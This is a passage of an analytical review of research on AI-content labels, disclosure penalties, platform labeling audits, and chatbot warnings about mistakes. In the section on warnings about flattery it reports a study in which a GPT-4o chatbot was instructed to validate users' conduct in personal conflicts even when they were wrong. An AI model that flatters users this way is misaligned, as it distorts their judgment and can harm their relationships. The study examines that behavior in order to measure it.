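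The result depends partly on the mix of posts. In this experiment, an AI image was as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one, so the label was no evidence of whether a claim was true. In a feed where AI images mostly illustrate false claims, people who treated the label as a sign of falsehood would make better decisions on average, although they would still reject the true claims that carried it. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking websites, so they had to rewrite the captions of false posts to make them true. This is only weak evidence that AI images in ordinary feeds mostly illustrate false claims, because fact-checkers look for falsehoods.

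Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels generally reduced belief in AI-generated images, but all the images they tested were misleading. The same labels might have reduced belief in accurate images by just as much, so the drop in belief does not show that labels help people tell accurate images from misleading ones.

### Labels that made false posts more believable

In a study from China, *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) found that an AI label made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible.

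For one experiment, GPT-4 wrote posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network, on topics such as cancer risks from food, washing food, heart health and eye disease. It based the correct posts on articles from an official Chinese website that debunks science rumors, and the false ones on the rumors themselves. Between March and May 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of four correct and four false posts from 1 to 5, knowing that some would be false. Each post appeared at random either with no label or under a line of red text warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". AI had written every post, so the label was always accurate but gave no information about which posts were true.

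The coefficients in Lin and Zhang's statistical model imply the following average ratings, relative to correct posts without a label:

| | Correct posts | False posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0 | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| AI label | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Effect of the label | −0.21 | +0.71 | −0.92 |

Without labels, people rated correct posts 0.83 points higher than false ones. With labels, they rated the false posts slightly higher, though that difference could be due to chance. The labels seem to have eliminated people's ability to tell the two apart.

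The label raised the credibility of false posts by 1.05 points for food safety but, judging from the overall average, by only about 0.4 points for disease prevention.

The label made participants worse at telling correct posts from false ones, whether their attitudes toward AI were relatively negative or relatively positive. It raised the credibility of false food posts by 0.69 points among those with relatively negative attitudes and by 1.42 points among those with relatively positive ones. It lowered the credibility of correct food posts by 0.44 and 0.19 points, respectively. How relevant participants found the topic made no consistent difference.

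Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective, so at first the label makes a false but factual-sounding post more convincing. They suggest that people also see AI as cold and lacking in human expertise, so the label makes them think less of a good explanation. Lin and Zhang add that Chinese media and officials have long been optimistic about technology, which could explain why Western studies hadn't found the same pattern. This account fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it, and it isn't obvious why the first reaction should be stronger for false posts and the second for correct ones.

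A simpler explanation is that the label made people less sure of themselves. Lin and Zhang chose their posts by asking 50 people to rate drafts, and kept only correct posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If readers became unsure, their ratings would move toward the middle of the scale, lowering the scores of correct posts and raising those of false ones. People would still be judging worse, but not necessarily because they thought of AI as objective. Uncertainty can't fully explain the result either, because on its own it would make the gap disappear only if people completely ignored the content of labeled posts.

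The choice of posts also limits the result. The false posts were deliberately unconvincing, so their ratings had more room to rise than to fall. The experiment included no convincing falsehoods, which are the ones people most need labels to help with. It also used only four false posts, so one or two unusual posts could have had a large influence. Lin and Zhang found no significant differences among the posts, but they acknowledge that they had too few posts to detect such differences reliably.

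The wording of the label may also matter. "Detected" suggests that a system had examined the post, and readers may have assumed that the same system would have flagged a falsehood. A label in which the author discloses using AI wouldn't give that impression. Participants rated each post with a single question, which makes individual ratings noisier, but random noise wouldn't produce such a consistent pattern. A bigger problem is that participants rated credibility without having to make a reliance decision, such as whether to eat the food or change how they washed it. Finally, the data are from early 2024, and people have had much more experience of AI since then.

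When the effects are compared as shares of each scale's range, the fall for correct posts seems more trustworthy than the rise for false ones. The fall was about 5% of the range, close to the 4.1% that Wang and colleagues found in Britain and not far from the 2.66 percentage points in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment. The rise was about 18%, far larger than either of those effects and in the opposite direction from what Altay and Gilardi found for false headlines.

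Li and Yang (2024) came closest to a replication in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility*. They recruited 800 people through the same Chinese survey platform in April 2024 and also used a mix of accurate and inaccurate health content. Half the participants saw a yellow warning sign with the words "Content generated by AI". Overall, the label had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

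In Li and Yang's experiment, as in Lin and Zhang's, the label increased people's willingness to share misinformation, but only slightly, and there was no crossover of similar size. Both studies were done in the same country, on the same platform and in the same season, so Chinese attitudes toward AI can't be the whole explanation. However, Li and Yang recruited everyone in the labeled group before they started on the unlabeled group. If different kinds of people signed up later, that could have hidden a real effect.

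It's quite plausible that AI labels make people doubt correct science posts. It's much less certain that they make false posts more believable, and I would want to see that result replicated with convincing falsehoods, more posts and a plainer label before basing a policy on it.

### Checking the source

Supporters of disclosure often hope that it will lead people to check what they read. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 40 people each read 12 short news articles. The articles were all based on stories by mainstream news organizations. ChatGPT had lightly edited some and largely written the others.

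The first four articles had no AI disclosure. For the other eight, one group saw a single line above each article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The other group saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see the source. They believed their tokens were limited, so each check would leave them fewer for later articles. After every four articles, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet that had published them.

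| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles whose source people checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Average trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Would subscribe | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |

People who saw the detailed disclosure trusted the articles less, checked more sources, and were less willing to subscribe. The fall in trust came entirely from lifestyle articles, and trust in political articles barely changed. The one-line disclosure also increased checking but left trust about the same.

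These numbers are uncertain. The researchers excluded six people who hadn't noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, even though they were instructed to read it. That left 34 people. The 27.8% who would subscribe is only 10 of 36 decisions, and the overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance.

The articles without a disclosure also always came first. Since people thought tokens were scarce, they may have saved them for later articles, which would have increased checking of the articles with disclosures even if the disclosures had no effect. Some said in interviews that they used a token because they had reached the last article. The most common reason for checking was curiosity about the topic, which 22 people mentioned, while 19 mentioned trust and only four mentioned AI.

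Even if people did check more, that wouldn't show that they made better decisions. A token revealed only the original news organization's logo and headline. Those could reassure a reader that the story had a real source, but they couldn't show whether ChatGPT had distorted the details. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone caught an error.

The lower trust would be an improvement if readers became warier mainly of the outlets that make the most mistakes, but researchers can't tell this from trust scores unless they also know how reliable each outlet is.

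The fall in subscriptions is also hard to interpret because a reader can have good reason not to subscribe even if every article is accurate. One participant saw no need to subscribe to an outlet that made most of its articles with AI, since anyone could get the same news directly.

Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organizations could favor short disclosures, partly because these maintain trust. Publishers have good reason to want that, but trusting an article benefits readers only if it deserves their trust. Most participants preferred the detailed disclosure, and several who preferred a single line wanted the option to click on it for more.

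Listing sources may do more than describing the AI's role. Altay and Gilardi cite an American study by Toff and Simon in which readers trusted articles less, but didn't find them less accurate, when a label attributed them to AI. The loss of trust was much smaller when readers could also see the sources the AI had used.

### Health messages and medical advice

Underreliance can be especially costly in medicine, where rejecting good advice may do as much harm as following bad advice. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people saw public health messages. Those who learned at the start that AI had produced the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. The messages were of professional quality with no obvious flaws, so the disclosure seems to have made people learn less from good material. Supporters hope a label will make people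 read more carefully, but here it may have led them to pay less attention. (Hiding AI use had its own cost, as people who found out afterward lost trust in the source.)

How credible people find health advice may depend less on its source than on whether it seems intuitive. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when the researchers attributed it to a licensed nurse than when they attributed it to AI, but this difference was modest compared with the effect of intuitiveness. Good medical advice is sometimes surprising, so people who judge advice this way will reject some good advice whoever it comes from, and a label identifying the source doesn't help with that.

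People do have some ability to tell good AI advice from bad, however. *But it sounded confident* describes an experiment with both accurate and inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, in which accuracy had the strongest effect on trust. Participants generally recognized accurate advice as trustworthy and often, but not always, spotted the inaccurate advice. The experiment doesn't show that an AI label would improve this ability, because all the advice came from AI. Adding a disclaimer had mixed effects on whether participants wanted a second opinion.

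Much less is known about how real patients react. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on a review of AI in patient communication, notes that none of the reviewed studies measured trust directly. It calls for trials that compare AI-supported messages with ordinary ones and measure whether patients understand them, follow the advice and stay safe. Those outcomes are much closer to reliance than a credibility rating is.

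### Which experiments measured judgment?

Only experiments that include both right and wrong content, and vary the label, can show whether the label improved judgment.

| Experiment | What happened with the label | Could it show better discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | No significant change in persuasion | No, the researchers had corrected the errors |
| Wang and colleagues | Slightly lower perceived accuracy | No, each person saw one article |
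| Prajod and colleagues | More checking and, with detailed disclosure, fewer subscriptions | No, they didn't measure whether readers caught errors |
| *The disclosure dilemma* | Lower credibility and less learning | No, the messages had no obvious flaws |
| Altay and Gilardi | Similar discount for true and false headlines | Yes, and found no sign of it |
| Li and Yang | No significant overall change in perceived accuracy | Yes, and found no sign of it |
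| *That's another doom I haven't thought about* | Slightly worse discrimination | Yes, and found the opposite |
| Lin and Zhang | Much worse discrimination | Yes, and found the opposite |

The first four experiments measured changes in attitudes or behavior that could be good or bad. The last four could have detected better judgment, but none did. However, participants in those four judged posts and headlines as they read them, and the experiments didn't measure whether anyone looked anything up. A label that shows only where something came from was unlikely to help much under those conditions. It might help people who have the time and means to check, such as the judge with twelve citations, but none of these experiments tested that.

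## Who discloses, and what do people infer when there is no label?

In the label experiments, researchers chose which posts to label and attached the labels themselves. Outside the laboratory, a label appears only if the person who used AI discloses it or a platform detects it. Readers then see both labeled and unlabeled material, and how they treat the unlabeled material depends on what they think a missing label means.

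### The cost of admitting AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people trust somebody less after that person discloses using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

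*The transparency dilemma* found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew about the AI use. The reduction was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

Trust still fell when the discloser softened the disclosure by explaining that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. Altay and Gilardi found that a similar explanation stopped people from rating AI-labeled headlines lower. Both findings can hold because Altay and Gilardi asked about headlines, whereas Schilke and Reimann asked about people, and a reader can believe that a report is correct while thinking its author lazy.

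A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), supports this interpretation. They analyzed written interviews, then ran an experiment with invented scenarios and repeated it. They traced the loss of trust to three perceptions: that using AI isn't the normal way to do such work, that the person isn't committed to the job, and that the result doesn't reflect the person's own judgment. None of these is a belief that the work contains mistakes, so a reader who trusts the discloser less hasn't necessarily learned anything about which parts to check.

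Disclosure doesn't always bring a penalty. In the news experiment by Prajod and colleagues, a one-line disclosure left trust in the articles about the same. Still, people deciding whether to disclose can reasonably expect some penalty.

Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. This is a reason to disclose, but only for people who think exposure is likely. Suppose disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20% and exposure would lower it by 30% (the 30% is invented). Disclosing then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. That chance is probably far lower for a few AI-polished paragraphs.

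Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty can encourage concealment and punish people who comply, even if their work is just as good. The penalty could also make the label misleading. If careful people are more likely to obey the rule, the AI label will tend to appear on careful users' work, while careless users' work circulates without it. Readers who check unlabeled documents less closely would then scrutinize the careful work more than the careless work.

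Creators on social media have a similar worry. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed one who made finance posts for Instagram and used AI to adapt images to the page layout. The creator considered these edits too minor to disclose, and feared that disclosing them would make viewers think the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Evidence on whether labels reduce engagement is mixed. The research group AI Forensics, in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI posts on TikTok, but *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two studies from 2026 in which engagement declined for labeled content.

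### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have an argument, known as unraveling, that people will disclose even without a rule. Suppose five sellers have products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can prove its quality for free or stay silent, but none can lie. If they all stayed silent, buyers would assume the average quality, 3, so the sellers with 4 and 5 do better to prove theirs. The remaining sellers now average 2, and once buyers realize this, the seller with 3 discloses too. That leaves an average of 1.5, which prompts the seller with 2 to disclose. Only the seller with 1 stays silent, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's quality is 1.

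The argument fails if buyers think too highly of sellers who stay silent. If buyers keep assuming that a silent seller is average, the sellers with 1 and 2 can stay silent and buyers will overestimate both.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found this pattern in a simple game where one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients weren't skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much the informed players withheld depended closely on how skeptical they expected recipients to be, and on average those expectations were accurate.

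People rarely get feedback in the situations that AI labels cover. Someone who scrolls past an unlabeled picture will almost never find out whether AI made it, and so has little chance to learn from being too trusting.

Unraveling starts with the people who have the best news. The sellers could prove theirs, but in AI disclosure the best news is "I didn't use AI", which is hard to prove. A novelist who used AI can make the same claim as one who didn't, so readers have no reason to think worse of novelists who say nothing.

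A missing label can also have many innocent causes. Recipients in the dot experiments knew that an adviser had chosen not to disclose, but an unlabeled photograph is much more ambiguous. A person may have taken it, the law may exempt whoever posted it, the platform may have failed to read its hidden mark, or somebody may have removed that mark on purpose. A reader who assumed that every unlabeled photograph was AI-generated would reject many real ones. How suspicious readers should be depends on how much AI material goes unlabeled.

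### How much AI content carries a label?

Labeling was inconsistent before the Chinese and EU rules took effect. AI Forensics collected TikTok posts twice in June 2025 and found that 58% of the AI content in the first collection and 41% in the second had no label. On Instagram, three of 13 posts with AI images had a label.

*Drowning in AI Slop* audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube just after the EU's labeling duties began. In late August 2026, the researchers collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with AI terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They examined 500 by eye and identified 75 deepfakes. Those whose views they could count had a median of 160,000 views. Of the 43 deepfakes found through searches on political and security topics, 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label.

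Labels were generally much more common on deepfakes found through searches for AI terms. People who tag a video "madewithai" probably aren't trying to fool anyone, so labels seem to be missing most often from the videos where they would be most useful.

The 33% figure is based on only 43 deepfakes, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers could count only the fakes they recognized, so they may have missed the most convincing ones. Some of the posts were up to three years old. Posting an unlabeled deepfake isn't always illegal, since the AI Act exempts individuals who post for personal reasons. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent deepfake labels among the steps that very large platforms can take against serious risks, but it doesn't strictly require them.

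The same researchers also ran a more controlled test. On 21 September 2026, they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them to see whether the platforms would label them automatically. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of AI. After 24 hours, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads. An earlier test by the publication Indicator, using tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI, had found lower labeling rates on the three platforms that both tests covered.

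| Platform | Uploads labeled in Indicator's test | Uploads labeled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The tests used different files, so some of the improvement may not be real. The misses are still surprising, because nobody had tried to remove the hidden marks from these files. TikTok says it reads C2PA, an industry standard for recording how a file was made, yet it labeled neither of the files from OpenAI's tools, though both carried a C2PA record. The platforms also stripped most of the marks from the files they processed, although watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read seem to have survived. If somebody downloads a labeled video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore be unable to recognize it as AI-generated.

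The audit can't show how well China's stricter measures work, since it didn't cover the platforms that operate inside the country.

#### Counting undisclosed AI text

Compliance is harder to measure for writing, because plain text usually carries no hidden record of AI use. Researchers can instead compare how many authors declare AI use with how many texts an AI detector flags. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues that ran a detector on 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon's sales records. Some of the books with substantial AI text sold well, and none of them disclosed AI use. This suggests that authors may disclose little when disclosure is optional, but it doesn't measure compliance with a mandatory rule.

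The number of authors who appear to be hiding AI use also depends on the detector. Dibia warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. If no author had used AI, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written books would still flag about 720 of the 14,419, and their authors would appear to be hiding AI use.

Journals that require authors to declare AI use face the same difficulty. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 authors truthfully declare AI use, and a detector that catches 80% of AI-assisted papers flags 200. If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the other papers, about 200 authors used AI and half of them declared it. If it wrongly flags 10%, only about 143 used AI and 70% declared it. At 15%, the estimate falls to about 77 authors, fewer than the 100 who declared AI use. Estimates of compliance are therefore unreliable without the detector's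 error rates on the kind of text in question. Even an accurate detector may flag uses that the journal allows without a declaration, such as light editing.

### When some images have labels and others don't

If people expect AI content to carry a label, unlabeled items may seem more genuine than they would if nothing were labeled. This implied authenticity effect resembles a 2020 finding by Pennycook and colleagues that putting fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings.

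Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, mostly about politics. Six contained AI-made or AI-altered images that had circulated on social media, and six contained news photographs of real events. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

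Both labels lowered ratings of labeled images by about 0.09 points, or 0.27 standard deviations. The effects were almost identical, which suggests that people treated either wording as a general warning. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019 points, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the drop for labeled images.

Whether that gain does harm depends on which unlabeled images received it.

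| Image | Change in rating when some posts had labels | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI image with a label | −0.09 | Yes |
| Real photograph | +0.024 | Yes |
| AI image without a label | +0.011 | No |

The gain seems to have been mainly for real photographs (+0.024, compared with +0.011 for unlabeled AI images). However, the difference could easily be chance, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to settle the matter. The unlabeled AI images may have gained nothing, or as much as the real ones.

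On these figures, the labels helped people overall. Ratings of real photographs rose by 0.024, while ratings of AI images, half of them labeled, fell by about 0.04 on average, so the gap widened by roughly 0.065. But the label was unusually informative in this experiment, because the AI images came from a fact-checking team's work and the real photographs all showed real events.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, AI labels increased belief in false claims shown with real photographs, but not in true claims. Greater trust in real photographs can therefore be harmful. For example, a missing AI label can make a real but falsely dated photograph of an old flood more convincing. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the platform would label anything false, or that the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception.

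In that experiment, a third of the labels were wrong for one group. These participants still relied on labels, and were more likely to believe false claims with AI images than people who saw every AI image labeled. This shows that people lose the protection of a label when it is missing. It doesn't show that unlabeled fakes become more believable than they would be if nothing were labeled, because this comparison was only between the two labeling systems.

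The German results can be used to estimate roughly how much coverage a platform needs before labels reduce belief in fakes on average. If a label lowers the rating of a fake by 0.092 points and each unlabeled fake gains 0.011, the two effects cancel out when about 11% of fakes carry labels. If the gain for unlabeled fakes were three times as large, the break-even point would be about 26%. The 33% that the audit found is above both figures, but its margin of error extends below the higher one. The estimate also assumes that the gain stays the same as coverage rises, but people may well trust unlabeled content more when labels seem reliable. Even if labels reduce belief in fakes on average, a propagandist who strips the hidden mark from a fabricated war video still gets whatever extra credibility the labels on other people's videos provide.

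### Real photographs that people take for AI

Labels could also help by reassuring people that a real picture is real. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* that many people need this reassurance but labels provide little of it.

In one experiment, 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics' writing. Some saw the original news agency photograph, with or without the agency's credit. Others saw a closely matched AI image, with or without a line identifying it as AI-generated. Participants then chose whether to request the site's newsletter, and afterward said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

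| Image | Said it was AI-generated | Requested the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without any text under the picture, people called the real photograph AI slightly more often than they did the AI image, and were about as accurate as if they had guessed. The credit and the label raised the average share of correct answers only from about 49% to 54%. Nearly half of the people who saw the words "AI-generated image" under the picture still said it wasn't AI.

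Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the article on average, so they weren't just rushing. But they had to answer from memory and couldn't say they were unsure. Many may not have noticed the small line below the picture. A platform label on top of an image would be harder to miss.

The type of image and the text under it made no significant difference to newsletter requests. People's beliefs about the image seemed to matter much more. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they thought less of the news site, even when the photograph was real. Rejecting the site over a real photograph is underreliance, because the site loses readers for something it didn't do.

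Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behavior, but the causation may partly run in reverse. They randomly assigned the images, not the beliefs, and people who already distrust a news site may be quicker to call its photographs fake. When the researchers looked only at the change in belief caused by the labels, the effect on the site's perceived quality remained, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether that effect did too.

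Each participant saw only one image, so the experiment couldn't produce an implied authenticity effect, but it does suggest that the effect has limits. People can take a missing label as reassurance only if they notice labels and believe that the system catches most AI images, and many don't believe that it does. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, one group saw a label on every AI image, yet 67.3% of them said they had noticed AI images without one. The question itself may have prompted this answer. But the same experiment found that labels on other posts affected which claims people believed, so someone can doubt the system when asked about it and still rely on it while scrolling.

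When nobody discloses, some readers decide for themselves whether AI wrote the text. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that in 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected AI had written the book. For books about generative AI, the figure was 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" mostly to mean shallow. Others had evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. A disclosure rule would help this second group least, because they already had a reason to distrust the book.

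For photographs, C2PA records can give honest people the proof that unraveling requires. YouTube now displays the words "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when the file's C2PA record confirms it. If many cameras and platforms supported these records, people would gradually become suspicious of news photographs without one, and nobody would have to disclose using AI. But the record has to survive the upload, and viewers have to notice the label. A line in the description may work no better than the agency's credit did in Britain, where 43% of the people who saw the credit still thought the photograph was AI-generated.

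## Do notices and warnings stop people from following wrong AI answers?

People who open a chatbot usually already know that its answers come from AI, so a notice can improve their decisions only by making them doubt wrong answers more than right ones. That is hard to do when the notice is the same for every answer. The airline passenger sees "this assistant can make mistakes" beside both the wrong answer about her discount and the right answer about her second bag.

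### Warnings about flattery

Chatbots often agree with users and validate them even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warnings protect people from it. Each of the 2,610 participants had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded somebody or interfered in someone else's business. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

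One group saw no notice, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The simplest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot, how much they had been in the right, and whether they intended to apologize, make things better or change something about themselves.

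The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes.

| Outcome | "This chatbot is AI" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
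| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain AI notice, which is close to what the companion-chatbot laws ask for, had no detectable effect on anything.

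The flattery warnings lowered trust slightly. At the largest effect, −0.18, a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Neither warning reliably changed whether people thought they had been in the right or whether they intended to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, but their results don't separate the two so clearly. The longer warning's estimated effect was −0.11 on trust in the chatbot's performance and −0.09 on people's belief that they were right. Only the first is statistically significant, but they are nearly the same size. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and for both flattery warnings the interval for people's belief that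 they were right extends past that. The warnings may therefore have had a small but useful effect on that belief. There is firmer evidence that the longer warning had no useful effect on making amends, because that interval stops at 0.09.

Earlier experiments found that a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to repair a conflict. This experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much of that harm remained despite the warnings. It is also unknown who was at fault in these disputes. Some participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong, and a warning that changed their minds would have made their judgment worse.

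Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may distrust a flatterer and still come away feeling justified because flattery works through feelings. Neither warning changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. The researchers also point out that people readily accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. Someone who reads that chatbots flatter their users may agree, yet still believe her own chatbot is right that her sister was being unreasonable.

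### Reminders to check

A warning about mistakes could work better than one about flattery, because people can often check a factual or logical answer. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues cited earlier, one group saw a disclaimer after every piece of AI advice. It began "Remember to verify this information" and included a note that the AI might not know the user's full context. Participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, once before and once after seeing the advice for each.

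On the logic questions, the advice was either right or wrong. For the jars, the researchers measured how far people moved from their own estimate toward the AI's. Someone who first guessed 400, saw advice of 800, and settled on 600 had moved halfway. The researchers used three cutoffs for how much movement counted as following the advice.

| Task and cutoff | Good advice followed, no disclaimer | Good advice followed, disclaimer | Bad advice followed, no disclaimer | Bad advice followed, disclaimer |
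|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Jars, any movement | 91% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| Jars, more than halfway | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
| Jars, nearly all the way | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

On the logic questions, people followed less bad advice with the disclaimer and, if anything, more good advice. Their appropriate reliance ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.04). The percentages imply that d′ rose from about 0.26 to 0.70 while the general tendency to accept advice hardly changed, so the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. People also gained less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice, which didn't happen with either of the other two aids tested.

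On the jars, people gave the advice less weight overall with the disclaimer, but the ratio didn't improve significantly at any cutoff. At the halfway cutoff, people followed eight percentage points less bad advice and six points less good advice. d′ was 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it, so trust fell about equally for good and bad advice. At the strictest cutoff, people followed 11 points less bad advice and eight points less good advice. Only the 11-point fall was significant. The drops in following good advice may be due to chance, but if they are real, they cancel most of the benefit.

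One plausible reason for the difference is that people could act on the reminder in the logic task by working through the argument and the five possible answers again. They couldn't verify the number of chickpeas in a photograph, since many were hidden behind others, so they could only act on the disclaimer by trusting the advice a bit less.

This good result is fragile, however. About 100 people saw the disclaimer, and each answered only two logic questions. The researchers compared three aids on two tasks, with several scores for each, and this was the only significant improvement in the ratio. The disclaimer didn't significantly increase the number of correct answers. Participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that it might stop working with long use. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the same concern about standardized disclaimers that appear under every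 kind of response.

### The ChatGPT warning and medical students

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested wording much closer to what people see every day. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other, and they could then switch. Half the students saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

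Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). The true rate with the warning could plausibly be from about 8% to 32%, so the warning might have halved the number of switches or doubled it. The title says that the warnings fail, but the trial was too small to establish that.

The study also didn't test overreliance, because the researchers deliberately made each case fit both diagnoses, so neither taking the advice nor rejecting it was an error. The students also gave the advice little weight, moving on average only 15% of the way toward it, half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning couldn't reduce it much further. If professionals commonly trust AI this little, a general warning addresses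 the wrong error, because people who ignore most advice need help recognizing the good advice.

The warning may have had one benefit. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who hadn't. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It would count as a benefit because students who write down a reason have at least thought about the advice.

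### How weak are general warnings?

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. A company can put the same warning under every answer without knowing which answers are wrong, so the warning doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

The conclusion is reasonable, but only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer, and they used different tasks, so they are weak evidence for ranking warnings last. Two are the experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Kıyak and colleagues. In the third, by Spearing and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. When Bo and colleagues tested a plain disclaimer alongside two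 more elaborate aids, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio on the logic questions.

Blanchard and colleagues add that the company that posts the disclaimer usually also advertises the system. If an airline promotes its assistant as reliable, passengers may assume the answers have already been checked and give less weight to a disclaimer in small print. None of the reviewed studies measured the effects of advertising and disclaimers together.

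A warning about the AI's mistakes can also address the wrong problem. The review describes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to assess ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. The models' lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of those failures, so a reminder that AI makes mistakes probably wouldn't have prevented them.

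#### Who checks, and when?

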